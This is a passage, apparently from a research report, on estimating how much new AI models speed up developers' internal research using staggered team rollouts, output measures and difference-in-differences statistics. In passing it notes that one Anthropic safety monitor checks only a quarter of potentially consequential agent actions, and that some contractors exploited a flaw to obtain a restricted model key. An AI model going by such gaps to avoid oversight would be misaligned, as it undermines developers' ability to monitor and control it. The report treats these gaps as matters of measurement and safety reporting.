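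Developers already have much of the necessary data. Before releasing Mythos Preview to its staff, Anthropic replayed a week of real prompts from its internal coding agents to see how the model would respond. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal tasks from Codex, the company's coding agent. Both exercises required stored records of what staff ask AI to do. Anthropic has since extended its safety monitoring to most internal use of its frontier models as agents, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

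Safety monitoring doesn't produce a count of use, though. By Mowshowitz's account of the August 2026 risk report, one of Anthropic's monitors checks only a quarter of the potentially consequential actions by common coding agents, and some employees aren't covered. The underlying logs are more complete, but their labels can mislead. For almost a year, traffic from roughly 50,000 outside vendors' workers was labeled "internal use". Counting staff use by that label would have included 133 million exchanges unrelated to Anthropic's research teams.

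A large enough staff survey can fill some gaps. Anthropic's survey on the strengths and limits of Mythos Preview had 18 respondents, too few to draw conclusions about separate teams. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* asked Anthropic for more detailed answer options in its surveys of internal use. Anthropic could also ask respondents which team they were on and in which week they started using the model.

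### What developers have published

Anthropic has published the clearest dates for Mythos Preview. With earlier models, staff could use a snapshot as soon as the company judged it ready. For Mythos Preview, the company added a 24-hour review during which only a small testing group had the model, and Anthropic's coding agents could not use it. Alignment, interpretability and security teams ran about a dozen sets of tests, and research leaders reviewed the findings before lifting these restrictions. Widespread internal use began on 24 February, and a small number of outside partners got the model on 7 April.

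Those six weeks were a gap between Anthropic and its partners. The only gap between groups of staff that Anthropic describes is the single day of testing, which is far too short to detect a change in research output. Comparing the whole company with outsiders over the six weeks would be a poor substitute, because the outsiders do different work and don't share Anthropic's computing clusters, hiring or management.

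Model 2, the internal model that Anthropic first deployed only in places with better controls, is a more promising case. Mowshowitz reports that the review before internal use was short and consisted mostly of discussions among key stakeholders. He doesn't say when the limited deployment began or ended. By August, staff were using Model 2 and Mythos 5 "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*.

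Model 2 may also have had a measurable effect on research speed. On CoBench, a test of whether a model can diagnose problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved, Model 2 scored 62.8 percent and Mythos 5 scored 50.3 percent. On the company's composite capability index, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, or about a month of normal progress. Comparing the output of teams with and without Model 2 could have helped show which measure better reflected its value for research. Anthropic probably has the access dates, since METR used internal access dates for unreleased models in its November assessment.

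OpenAI's rollout of GPT-6 Astra had a similar order. The company required the model to pass alignment evaluations before internal use, then restricted its deployment for an initial period before making it more widely available to staff as a coding agent. OpenAI's account of the internal deployment doesn't say how long the restricted period lasted or who had access. It does mention that the company paused workloads that did not meet its new safeguards until they complied. A team could therefore have lost the model for a while after getting it, so the record needs stop dates as well as start dates. (OpenAI also stopped some training runs for two weeks that summer, which may have slowed teams whether or not they had Astra.)

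Astra's public release on 3 September was also staggered. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that selected organisations in an OpenAI access programme got it first, and that paying customers and developers would follow "in the coming days". A gap of days between companies is no more useful for measuring research speed than a one-day gap between teams.

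There is less public evidence for Google. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) quotes a passage from Google's safety framework on "high-stakes internal deployments", but the passage concerns safeguards rather than dates. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* notes that outside testers had a February 2024 version of Gemini 1.5 Pro for "a number of weeks". This shows that the model existed by then, but not which Google teams were using it.

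| Model | Evidence of use before release | Outside release | Known order inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | About six months of internal use | March 2023 | Not given |
| GPT-5 | METR had a version on 10 July 2025 | 7 August 2025 | Not given |
| Mythos Preview | Widespread internal use from 24 February 2026 | 7 April 2026, selected partners | Testing group for 24 hours, then wide use |
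| Model 2 | Heavy internal use by August 2026 | None planned | Places with better controls first |
| GPT-6 Astra | Restricted, then broader internal use | 3 September 2026 | Restricted period of unstated length |

The GPT-4 dates come from Delaney and colleagues, and the GPT-5 dates come from miclchen. Nobody could calculate an incremental uplift from this table because it includes no waiting team with a known start date.

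New laws may lead developers to disclose more, though perhaps not publicly. According to Delaney and colleagues, California and New York require large developers to report on the risks of internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models are asked to describe how they have used a model, including to develop other models. Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers also report how much the models contribute to research and how many people have each level of access, but they would put the access counts in a confidential annex for regulators because the details could help a malicious insider. Even those counts would not show which team had which model in a given week. An employee or invited evaluator with access to the company's records would have to work that out.

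Staggered access can also arise at a company that buys its models from someone else. In February 2026, Anthropic expected some other frontier developers to make substantial use of Opus 4.6. If one of them allowed Claude in some teams and banned it in others, perhaps to protect confidential code, the teams could be compared in the same way. A supplier can also withdraw a model. Delaney and colleagues cite a press report that Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to Claude. If only some teams at a company had relied on the model, they could be compared with the other teams before and after they lost access, on a clear date. The affected teams would need time to get used to a replacement, so measurements from their first weeks without the model would overstate its value.

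### Why some teams go first

Developers have several reasons for giving a team early access:

- Testing duties. Anthropic's small testing group had Mythos Preview first because its job was to look for problems. Hours spent attacking a model are not hours of ordinary research, and the record should mark them separately.
- Security. A team may have staff with the necessary clearance, or a computing cluster with better controls, as with Model 2.
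- Scarce computing power. A new model can be expensive to run, so a company may reserve it for the projects it values most.
- Enthusiasm. Some people ask for every new model on the day they hear about it.
- A deadline. A team that has to finish a training run by the end of the month might get the model early to help it along, or might turn it down to avoid changing tools at a bad time.
- Expected benefit. Managers may start with teams whose work suits the model, such as those that write a lot of code.

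Any of these could also make the early teams' output grow faster without the new model, so the record should include why each team got the model as well as when. Whoever makes the decision should write the reason down at the time, because once a team has done well, people can easily remember choosing it because the model suited its work and forget that its manager was the first to ask.

Recording which teams applied and were refused, and which were offered the model and declined, helps the evaluator choose comparison teams. A team that wanted the model in March but had to wait for a security check is probably a better comparison for an enthusiastic early team than one that showed no interest. It also helps if access was decided by a rule rather than by individual judgement. If every team on one cluster got the model on the same day, the evaluator can look up how those teams differed from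 the rest, but a manager's sense that a team was "ready" is much harder to check.

### Being offered the model and using it

Suppose that, after allowing for earlier differences, early teams produce 12 percent more than waiting teams. This is the effect of being allowed to use the new model, and it includes people on early teams who never used it. Leakage, meaning use of the new model by people on waiting teams, also reduces the measured effect.

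Leakage can happen without anyone breaking a rule. A colleague on an early team might run a job as a favour, or the company might upgrade a shared tool. Mowshowitz mentions that an automated reviewer based on Opus 4.8 checks code changes at Anthropic. If the company moved that reviewer to a newer model, every team that submitted code would be using the newer model, including teams not on the access list. People do sometimes get round restrictions, too. Mowshowitz describes a few contractors who exploited a flaw to obtain a key for Mythos Preview.

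Say that 80 percent of people on early teams use the new model and 20 percent of people on waiting teams do so as well, as in the second week of the table of invented teams. Set average output with the old model at 100, and let b be the number of points that using the new model adds. The average output of the two groups is then

early teams: 100 + 0.8b

waiting teams: 100 + 0.2b

The difference is 0.6b. If that is 12 points, b is 12 ÷ 0.6, or 20, so people who use the model produce 20 percent more. In general,

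effect of use = difference in output ÷ (share using it in early teams − share using it in waiting teams)

Statisticians call this the Wald estimator. The 12 has to be a percentage of output with the old model. In this example, early teams produce 116 and waiting teams 104, so the gap of 12 is 11.5 percent of waiting teams' output. If an evaluator had instead measured a gap of 12 percent of waiting teams' output, b would be 20.8.

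The same data give a third figure, the uplift for the whole company. If the company offered the model to everyone and 80 percent used it, output would be 16 percent (0.8 × 20) higher than if nobody had it. The incremental uplift is then 1.16 for the company and 1.20 for a person who uses the model. The company's figure is more useful for judging how fast its research is going, but it changes as more people take up the model. Anyone who publishes an uplift should state which of the two it is.

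The division depends on several assumptions, and the answer can move a good deal if they fail:

- Early and waiting teams would have had the same output without the new model, or their output would have changed by the same amount if the 12 comes from a difference-in-differences. Dividing by 0.6 magnifies any error here, so a head start of 3 points that had nothing to do with the model adds 5 points to the estimate.
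- Permission affects output only through a person's own use. If early teams also got extra chips worth 6 points, only 6 of the 12 points come from the model, and the effect of use is 10 percent. The assumption also fails if non-users benefit from their colleagues' use, or if waiting teams put off work until they get the model.
- Use means the same thing in both groups. If people on waiting teams have only occasional access and get half the benefit, the divisor is 0.8 − 0.1, and b is about 17.
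- The usage figures are right. If logs catch only a quarter of the leakage, so that 20 percent looks like 5 percent, the evaluator divides by 0.75 and gets 16 instead of 20.
- Nobody uses the model only because they were told to wait, or avoids it only because they were told they could have it. This is probably safe in most companies.

Even if all of this holds, the estimated 20 percent gain is an average only for people who use the model when they are allowed to and not otherwise. If the two groups contain similar people, this describes about 60 percent of each group. About 20 percent would use the model with or without permission, and another 20 percent would not use it in either case. Permission doesn't change what these people do, so the comparison doesn't measure their gains. People keen enough to get round a restriction may gain more than 20 percent, and people who ignore the model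 when they have it might gain less. The company-wide figure of 16 percent therefore also depends on the assumption that the keen users gain about as much as the 60 percent.

The comparison should be between teams that had permission to use the new model and teams that did not, rather than between users and non-users, because people decide for themselves whether to use it. If those who take it up were already producing 10 percent more than their colleagues when everyone used the old model, and the new one adds 20 percent, they will be 32 percent ahead (1.1 × 1.2 = 1.32). The usage logs are still needed for the divisor.

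For teams that rely on agents, the share of people using the model is a crude measure, so the evaluator could instead use the share of AI work done with it in the formula. In the second week of the invented record, that share would be 60 percent for the early team and 5 percent for the waiting team. The same 12 points would then imply a gain of about 22 percent for a team that moved all its AI work to the new model. This estimate assumes that each additional task moved to the model adds the same gain, which is doubtful because people tend to start with the tasks the model does best.

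Scaling up the estimate also scales up its uncertainty. If the 12-point difference has a standard error of 5 points, its 95 percent interval runs from about 2 to 22. After division by 0.6, the estimate is 20 and the interval runs from about 4 to 36, so the evidence that the model helps is no stronger than before. The uncertainty grows much larger as access spreads. If 50 percent of people in early teams and 40 percent in waiting teams use the model, the divisor is 0.1 and the same standard error becomes 50 points. By then the evaluator is better off using data from the first weeks, before the waiting teams had access.

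## Choosing a measure of research speed

Once an evaluator knows which teams had the model in which weeks, the next decision is what to count as output. The two-team example used completed experiments. Developers also have figures on code, agent use and staff opinion, and these can give very different answers about the same model. For a rollout study, a measure should meet four requirements:

1. It exists for every team, both before and after the early teams get the model.
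2. It responds within weeks, because the waiting teams will soon have the model too.
3. It means the same thing whichever model a team uses.
4. It tracks research progress, rather than activity that merely accompanies research.

A crude measure can still work, because some errors cancel. Suppose the logs record only half of every team's experiments. The early team's count falls from 30 to 15, the estimate of what it would have finished without the model falls from 24 to 12, and the uplift is still 1.25. But an error caused by the new model affects only the early teams, so it doesn't cancel. If the model writes 25 percent more lines than its predecessor for the same job, a count of lines will show an uplift of 1.25 even if research is no faster.

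| Measure | Exists for every team | Responds within weeks | Same meaning with either model | Tracks research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code merged | Mostly | Yes | No | Weakly |
| Experiments per researcher | Mostly | Yes | Doubtful | Partly |
| Time on comparable tasks | Only if set up in advance | Yes | Yes, if the tasks are fixed | Partly |
| Agents' success rate | Only for delegated work | Yes | No | Weakly |
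| Requests for technical help | Yes | Yes | Doubtful | Weakly |
| Self-reports | Yes | Yes | Doubtful | Uncertain |
| Milestones | Yes, but there are few | No | Mostly | Strongly |

### Agent use and merged code

The easiest figures to collect are about how much AI people use. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays, of eight hours each, for every workday of human labour. Before June, agents' total running time had been less than the humans'. The median researcher, ranked by agent use, was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices outside customers pay, and the 90th percentile more than $7,000. (OpenAI counts everyone in the research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure.)

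These figures measure research inputs rather than output. If a new model does in one hour what its predecessor did in three, agent hours may fall while research speeds up.

Anthropic's estimate that Claude leads 26 percent of its AI research and development has a similar limitation, because it describes who does the work and could rise sharply without the work getting any faster. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company drew up about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the degree of automation.

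Merged code, which is code accepted into a company's codebase, is at least an output. It has a date and an author, and it responds quickly. According to Kwa's account of Anthropic's figures, code per contributor was 2.5 times its 2021–2024 level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged. It also calls the factor of 8 "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality.

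Some of the extra code does jobs nobody would have done by hand. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic would not otherwise have spent four years of a person's time on them, so they don't represent four years of research progress.

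Merged code may also need fixing later. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged pull requests by AI agents and found that the odds of a later fix were 1.62 times those for human pull requests in the same repositories. At the time of merging, the pull requests that would later need a fix looked much like the rest. An evaluator would therefore have to wait for the fixes to appear, and by then the teams that started without the new model may have it.

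### A company that set out to double its pull requests

People may also change how they work to raise a count, especially when managers have made it a target. An unusually good test of this began in June 2025, when a software company's chief technology officer announced a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

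The company reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. To find out how much of this increase came from AI, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after first using AI with the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same over those months. Output rose by about 12 percent when a developer started using AI and rose further with heavier use. At April 2026 usage levels, it reached 1.46 times its level before the developer used AI.

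The rest of the rise came in early 2026, for users and non-users alike. Some of it may also be due to AI, for example through automated code review, so He and colleagues put AI's effect on the company's throughput between about 1.5 and 2.09. The lower figure is uncertain too. When they treated the effect of adopting AI as a single average step, they estimated it at 1.22 with their preferred method and at 1.14 and 1.18 with two stricter methods. Neither of the stricter estimates was significant at the 5 percent level.

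The developers do not seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31 to 22 percent. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. Output also did not jump when the target was announced, though it probably would have if people were gaming the count. But He and colleagues caution that none of this establishes how valuable the added code was.

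The effects on quality are harder to judge. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes fell slightly, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written pull request with a bug fix than with a new feature. The load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39 to 21 percent. AI review rose from about 19 to 84 percent of pull requests. The company's target measured the increase in output but not the decline in human review.

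A rollout study that lasts only a few weeks could measure an early speedup but miss a later slowdown. In an earlier study of open-source projects that adopted Cursor, He and other co-authors found a large but temporary rise in development speed and a lasting rise in code complexity and automated warnings, which later slowed the projects down.

He and colleagues also looked for an extra gain among AI users after the release of Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and found none that was statistically significant. This is weak evidence against such a gain, because the logs did not record who used which model, everyone could switch in the same month, and only 36 developers were still working without AI after the last release. They suggest staggered rollouts as one way to separate the effect of a better model from the effect of practice.

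### Kwa's conversion from code to research

Kwa's estimate that coding agents give Anthropic's researchers an uplift of more than 2 rests on a formula for converting code into research. Let M be the factor by which code output has risen, and β the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI. Uplift, U, is the factor by which researchers would have to speed up at everything to gain as much as they do from AI. If research combines code with other work according to a Cobb-Douglas formula, and AI doesn't speed up the other work, then

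U = M^β

With M = 8 and β = 0.5, U is √8, or about 2.83. The 0.5 is a guess, roughly the median of the values people told Kwa they found reasonable.

Cobb-Douglas builds in an assumption about how well extra code can make up for a shortage of other work, such as thinking and planning. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If code becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to other work, researchers raise the ratio of code to other work by σ percent. At σ = 0, research needs the two in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels. Cobb-Douglas is the case σ = 1, and above 1 code replaces other work more easily. For other values of σ, with g standing for the speed-up of an hour of coding,

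U = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

M = g^σ ÷ U^(σ−1)

With σ = 2 and β = 0.5, the first equation becomes U = 0.5g + 0.5 and the second becomes 8 = g² ÷ U. The solution is g ≈ 4.8 and U ≈ 2.9, which is hardly different from the Cobb-Douglas answer.

| σ | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift if M = 8 | Uplift if M = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 | 1.16 |
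| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 | 1.12 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 | 1.08 |

The speed-ups and time shares are for M = 8. When σ is low, researchers move time away from coding, so producing eight times as much code requires a large coding speed-up. When σ is high, they move time into coding, so a smaller speed-up is enough. The differences in speed-up and time share nearly cancel, but only because 8 is close to e² (about 7.4), where the formula is least sensitive to σ.

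When a new model is compared with its predecessor, M will usually be much smaller, and then σ matters. If early teams merge 1.25 times as much code as they would have with the old model, and they spent half their time coding with the old model (β = 0.5), the gain in research could be from 8 to 16 percent. Data on how researchers spend their time would narrow this range, because the share spent coding falls if σ is low and rises if it is high. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends that companies collect such data.

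Kwa's colleagues mostly dispute the assumptions about the code itself. In METR's 2025 trial, the ten programmers who had tasks both with and without AI allowed wrote an estimated 1.83 times as many lines when they could use it, with a range of 1.22 to 2.57. Dividing 8 by 1.83 to correct for this extra length gives 4.4. Kwa applies this correction to a version of the model in which AI speeds up important code less than routine code, and gets an uplift of 1.84 to 2.08, compared with 2.33 to 2.66 without the correction.

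Kwa doubts that longer code explains much of the rise, because Claude was already writing most of Anthropic's code when output was 2.5 times its old level, and output then more than tripled. But people may also write code that contributes little. At METR, for example, staff have used AI to redo a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check. The model also assumes that researchers divide their time to produce the most research, but some may spend more time coding just because it has become fun.

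Nate Rush, a co-author of METR's 2025 trial, gives these objections more weight. If AI's code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be, and about half of what remains has very little value, Anthropic has about 2.5 times as much real code. With β at 0.5, that gives an uplift of about 1.6. Rush agrees that an uplift of 2 is plausible but thinks Kwa infers too much from one measure. Kwa's central estimate of the uplift, after considering the objections, is about 2.5.

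Early and waiting teams may also need different conversions. Suppose the early team merges 1.5 times as much code as before and the waiting team 1.2 times, so the new model appears to account for a factor of 1.25. If the new model writes 10 percent more lines than the old one for the same job, the evaluator should divide the early team's 1.5 by 1.1 and leave the waiting team's 1.2 alone, which lowers the factor to 1.14.

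The exponent can also differ between teams. With σ = 1, a factor of 1.25 in code means an uplift of 1.17 for a team that spends 70 percent of its time coding. If the waiting team spends 30 percent of its time coding, the same factor will mean an uplift of 1.07 when it gets the model. The gain in code may itself vary with the codebase. In the study by He and colleagues, adopting AI raised output by 44 percent in repositories created since 2022 and by 12 percent in older ones, though the 12 percent increase was not statistically significant. An evaluator who applied an infrastructure team's figures to the whole company could badly overstate the uplift.

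### Experiments, tasks and requests for help

The number of experiments is a more direct measure of research than the amount of code. OpenAI reports that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, in data going back to January 2025. It notes that its computing power had also grown considerably, which would allow more experiments whatever model people used. In a rollout, the early team's extra experiments might use chips that the waiting teams would otherwise have had.

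The average experiment may also become less useful. Suppose a researcher used to run the 20 most promising experiments each month, and 5 of them changed what the team did next. With the new model, the researcher runs 30, but the extra 10 are less promising and only one of them changes what the team does next. The researcher now runs 1.5 times as many experiments but gets only 1.2 times as many useful ones.

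The purpose of experiments can change too. After security problems in July, OpenAI temporarily shut down part of its training system. For more than two weeks afterwards, most of the computing power for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) experiments on Astra-class models went to runs that tested safety and security improvements. A simple count of experiments would not distinguish these runs from others. One remedy is to have senior researchers rate the usefulness of a sample of experiments without knowing which model each team had.

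Timing comparable tasks avoids some of these problems if the evaluator fixes the tasks before the rollout, as Becker and colleagues did. An evaluator could also give the same half-day problem to people on teams that have the new model and people on teams still waiting for it. But research teams rarely have a stock of similar tasks. People also now run several agents at once, so a researcher might finish three tasks in parallel while each takes as long as before. METR thinks its 2025 trial may have understated AI's potential because the programmers worked on one task at a time.

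The success rate of agents is another possible measure. On the most open-ended coding tasks at Anthropic, the success rate, as judged by Claude, reached 76 percent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. OpenAI found that success rates generally rose from January to July, though people still had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours.

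People give better models harder work, so the success rate can fall when a model improves. For example, a team might give its old model only easy tasks, and the model succeeds at 80 percent of them. If the new model succeeds at 90 percent of easy tasks and 60 percent of hard ones, and the team gives it equal numbers of each, its overall success rate is 75 percent. OpenAI partly addresses this by grouping tasks by how long they would take a person. Even then, the rate leaves out the work that researchers do not give to agents.

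The number of requests for help is easy to count and changes quickly after a new model arrives. At OpenAI, posts have declined in one of the main channels where researchers ask other teams for technical support, and the company knows of no other human-run channel where posts have risen to match. Several teams that held office hours for researchers saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them. This is good evidence that agents have eased one bottleneck, but calculating an uplift from it would require knowing how much research time each request used to take. A new model may also lead researchers to ask more questions in its first weeks.

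### Surveys and transcripts

Surveys can cover every kind of research, including work that logs don't record, but their results depend heavily on wording. METR's May 2026 survey asked 349 technical workers about the value of their work in three ways, and the medians ranged from 1.4 to 2. Two of the questions should have produced nearly equivalent answers but did not. A change of wording could therefore move the median by more than an incremental uplift of 1.25 would.

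METR looked at the seven people who answered 10 or more to at least two of the value questions. It could view public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group, perhaps because they knew that participants' beliefs in the 2025 trial had differed from the measured results. METR advises companies to ask about value rather than speed, and to prefer surveying managers or productivity researchers over individual staff.

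Asking early and waiting teams the same question in the same week would remove some of the bias. Suppose the early team reports an uplift of 3 over no AI and the waiting team reports 2.5. If both exaggerate by the same proportion, the incremental uplift is 3 divided by 2.5, or 1.2. But people know which model they have, and if excitement about the new one makes the early team exaggerate by a further 10 percent, the true figure is 1.09.

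Analysing transcripts of people's sessions with coding agents is easier than timing their work. METR analysed 5,305 transcripts from seven of its technical staff in January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful output without AI. METR divided this estimate by the time staff spent, which it measured by adding up the ten-minute periods in which they typed at least one message. The resulting time savings ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold.

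METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound on uplift. In one of its examples, a researcher spends four hours on coding with a fourfold time saving and four hours in meetings with none. The day's work would have taken 20 hours without AI instead of 8, which is an uplift of 2.5. People also use agents for work they would otherwise have skipped. In eight pull requests that one staff member labelled, about 47 percent of the estimated time was for work the person would not have done without AI.

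The language model's estimates were typically within a factor of 2 or 3 of human ones and usually too high, though this is based on only 34 comparisons. The estimates are far too imprecise to measure total uplift. But in a rollout study, the evaluator would compare transcripts from early and waiting teams, so an error that inflated both sets of estimates by the same proportion would cancel. The error would not cancel if the language model rated work done with the new model as harder because the code was longer.

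### Milestones

A milestone is a result that the research was meant to produce, such as a training method good enough to go into the company's next model. Milestones are the most meaningful measure because a team can't reach one just by writing longer code or running many minor experiments. But they are rare. Suppose there are ten early teams and ten waiting teams, each team reaches a milestone every eight weeks on average without the new model, and the waiting teams get the model after six weeks. In those six weeks, the waiting teams will reach about 7.5 milestones. With an uplift of 1.25, the early teams will reach about 9.4.

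If milestones arrive independently, the 95 percent interval around that 1.25 runs from about 0.5 to 3.3. The evaluator would need roughly 300 milestones in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect.

Milestones also reflect work from before the rollout. If a project needs twelve weeks with the old model, and the team gets the new one when four weeks of work remain, an uplift of 1.25 shortens those four weeks to 3.2. The whole project then takes 11.2 weeks, so the apparent uplift is only 1.07.

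Smaller stages are a reasonable compromise. For each project, the evaluator can record when the team gets a first working version, gets a usable result, and decides whether to adopt or drop the idea. Dropping an idea should count as much as adopting it, since ruling ideas out is a large part of research. Research leaders should define the stages before anyone gets the new model, and someone who doesn't know which teams have the model should judge whether a team has reached each stage.

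Dating each stage separately also helps show where any speed-up occurs. OpenAI found that researchers' use of agents grew between January and August 2026 in every phase of the work, from designing experiments to communicating results, but high-level planning remained a minimal part of what the agents produced. A new model might therefore halve the time to a working version but leave the time to a decision unchanged. Work can also pile up between stages. At Anthropic, human code review has become a bottleneck because there is so much more code.

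## Calculating the effect from staggered start dates

The evaluator now has an output figure for each team in each week and knows from the access records which weeks each team had the new model. Calculating the effect is then mostly subtraction, but it is hard to choose what to subtract, especially when teams start on many different dates.

### Two groups and two periods

In an invented example, the early teams complete an average of 20 experiments a week before they get the new model and 30 a week afterwards. Over the same weeks, the waiting teams' average rises from 16 to 20.

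| | Before | After | Change | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early teams | 20 | 30 | +10 | 1.5 |
| Waiting teams | 16 | 20 | +4 | 1.25 |

The difference-in-differences is 10 − 4, or 6 experiments a week. With the old model, the early teams would have gone from 20 to 24, so the new model raised their output by 25 percent (6 ÷ 24), an incremental uplift of 1.25.

The waiting teams were slower from the start, but this doesn't bias the estimate, because only the change in their output enters the calculation. The calculation does depend on parallel trends, the assumption that without the new model both groups' output would have changed by the same amount. To state it formally, as Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022) do in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*, write Y₁ and Y₂ for a team's output before and after the early teams' start date. Y₂(new) is what the team would produce in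 the second period with the new model, and Y₂(old) is what it would produce with the old one. Parallel trends is then

E[Y₂(old) − Y₁(old) | early] = E[Y₂(old) − Y₁(old) | waiting]

where E[… | early] is the average over early teams. The evaluator can observe everything on the right, which comes to 4. On the left, nobody can observe Y₂(old), because the early teams have the new model by then. The assumption supplies the missing number: 20 + 4 = 24.

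The parallel trends assumption holds if each team's output is the sum of a permanent level for that team, a change shared by all teams in that period, and chance variation unrelated to who gets the model. Managers can then give the model first to their most productive teams without biasing the result, but the result will be biased if they choose teams that were about to speed up anyway. An evaluator has to check for this separately.

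The calculation also assumes that the early teams would have completed the same 20 experiments a week if no new model had been on the way. Economists call this second assumption no anticipation. Even if both assumptions hold, the 25 percent effect applies only to the early teams. The waiting teams might gain more or less when they get the model.

### Levels or ratios

Since uplift is a ratio, the evaluator could also do the whole calculation in ratios. The early teams' output rose by a factor of 1.5 and the waiting teams' by 1.25, so the uplift is 1.5 ÷ 1.25 = 1.2, or 20 percent. The early teams' estimated output with the old model is now 25 (20 × 1.25) instead of 24.

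Both calculations use the same four numbers but assume different versions of parallel trends. The first assumes that both groups would have gained the same number of experiments, and the second assumes that they would have grown by the same percentage. If output starts at a in one group and b in the other, and both would gain d experiments, they would grow by factors of 1 + d/a and 1 + d/b. These are equal only if a = b or d = 0, so both assumptions can hold only if the groups start at the same output or neither would have changed. In the report's first example, both teams started at 20, so both methods gave 1.25.

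The disagreement can be much larger than 5 percentage points. If the waiting teams had gone from 5 experiments to 9, the calculation in levels would still give an uplift of 1.25, a 25% speedup, because those teams still gained 4 experiments. The calculation in ratios would give an uplift of 1.5 ÷ 1.8, or 0.83, a slowdown of about 17%, because the waiting teams grew by a factor of 1.8.

When there are many teams, there are a few exceptions. Roth and Sant'Anna (2020), in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?*, prove that the assumption holds on every scale essentially only in three cases:

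- who gets access is as good as random;
- the distribution of output without the new model doesn't change over time in either group;
- each group is a mixture, in the same proportions, of people for whom access is as good as random and people whose output without the model is stable.

As an example of the third case, they describe two groups of workers. Half of each group is young, and young workers earn the same in both groups, with pay that rises over time. The other half is older, and their pay differs between the groups but never changes. Average pay then rises by the same amount in both groups, and so does the average logarithm of pay.

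Researchers can sometimes see from the data that these conditions fail. When Roth and Sant'Anna applied them to US wages between 2007 and 2015, the calculation implied a negative number of workers earning between about $5 and $7 an hour. Parallel trends therefore couldn't hold on every scale in those data, so a researcher would need a specific reason for choosing either dollars or percentages.

For a rollout, the reason for comparing ratios or levels has to come from what else was changing. A faster computing cluster that lets every team run a quarter more experiments multiplies output, which favours ratios. If the company gives every team enough extra chips for four more experiments, levels make more sense. Often both kinds of change happen at once, and an evaluator can then choose waiting teams whose output starts close to that of the early teams, publish both figures, and treat the gap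 between them as part of the uncertainty. It's best to pick the main scale before seeing the results.

To work in ratios with many teams, the evaluator takes the logarithm of each team's output, does the subtraction, and exponentiates the result. Here, ln 1.5 − ln 1.25 is 0.182, and e^0.182 is 1.2. This fails if a team completes no experiments in a week, because zero has no logarithm. Measuring output over longer periods usually solves this.

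### Why the usual regression can mislead

Most rollouts have more than two start dates. The traditional method is then a regression that fits each team's output in each period as

output = team's level + period's level + β × (1 if the team has the new model, 0 if not) + error

The first two terms are called team and period effects, and β is meant to be the effect of the model. β equals the difference-in-differences when there are two groups and two periods, but often doesn't when there are several start dates, which economists were slow to notice. In *Difference-in-Differences with Variation in Treatment Timing*, Goodman-Bacon (2018) found that half of 93 recent difference-in-differences papers in five economics journals studied treatments with varying start dates.

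A case with two teams and three periods shows the problem. Output is measured from each team's baseline and would stay at zero without the new model. Team A gets the model in period 2 and team B in period 3.

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 0 | 10 (has model) | 20 (has model) |
| Team B | 0 | 0 | 10 (has model) |

The model adds 10 experiments in a team's first period with it and 20 in the second. The three true effects (10, 20 and 10) average 13.3, but the regression estimates 5.

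Goodman-Bacon proves that β is always a weighted average of simple comparisons between two groups over two spans of time. In this case there are two of them:

1. From period 1 to period 2, A gains 10 and B gains nothing. The difference is 10, which is the correct effect for A in its first period.
2. From period 2 to period 3, B gets the model and gains 10. A already has the model and also gains 10, because its people are getting better at using it. The difference is 0.

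Each comparison gets a weight of one half, so β = ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5. Roth and colleagues call comparisons like the second "forbidden". In that comparison, the regression treats A as a control for B because A's access didn't change between periods 2 and 3. But A's output was still rising because of the model, and the regression subtracts that rise from B's gain.

Written in terms of the true effects, the estimate is

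β = 1 × 10 (A, period 2) − ½ × 20 (A, period 3) + ½ × 10 (B, period 3) = 5

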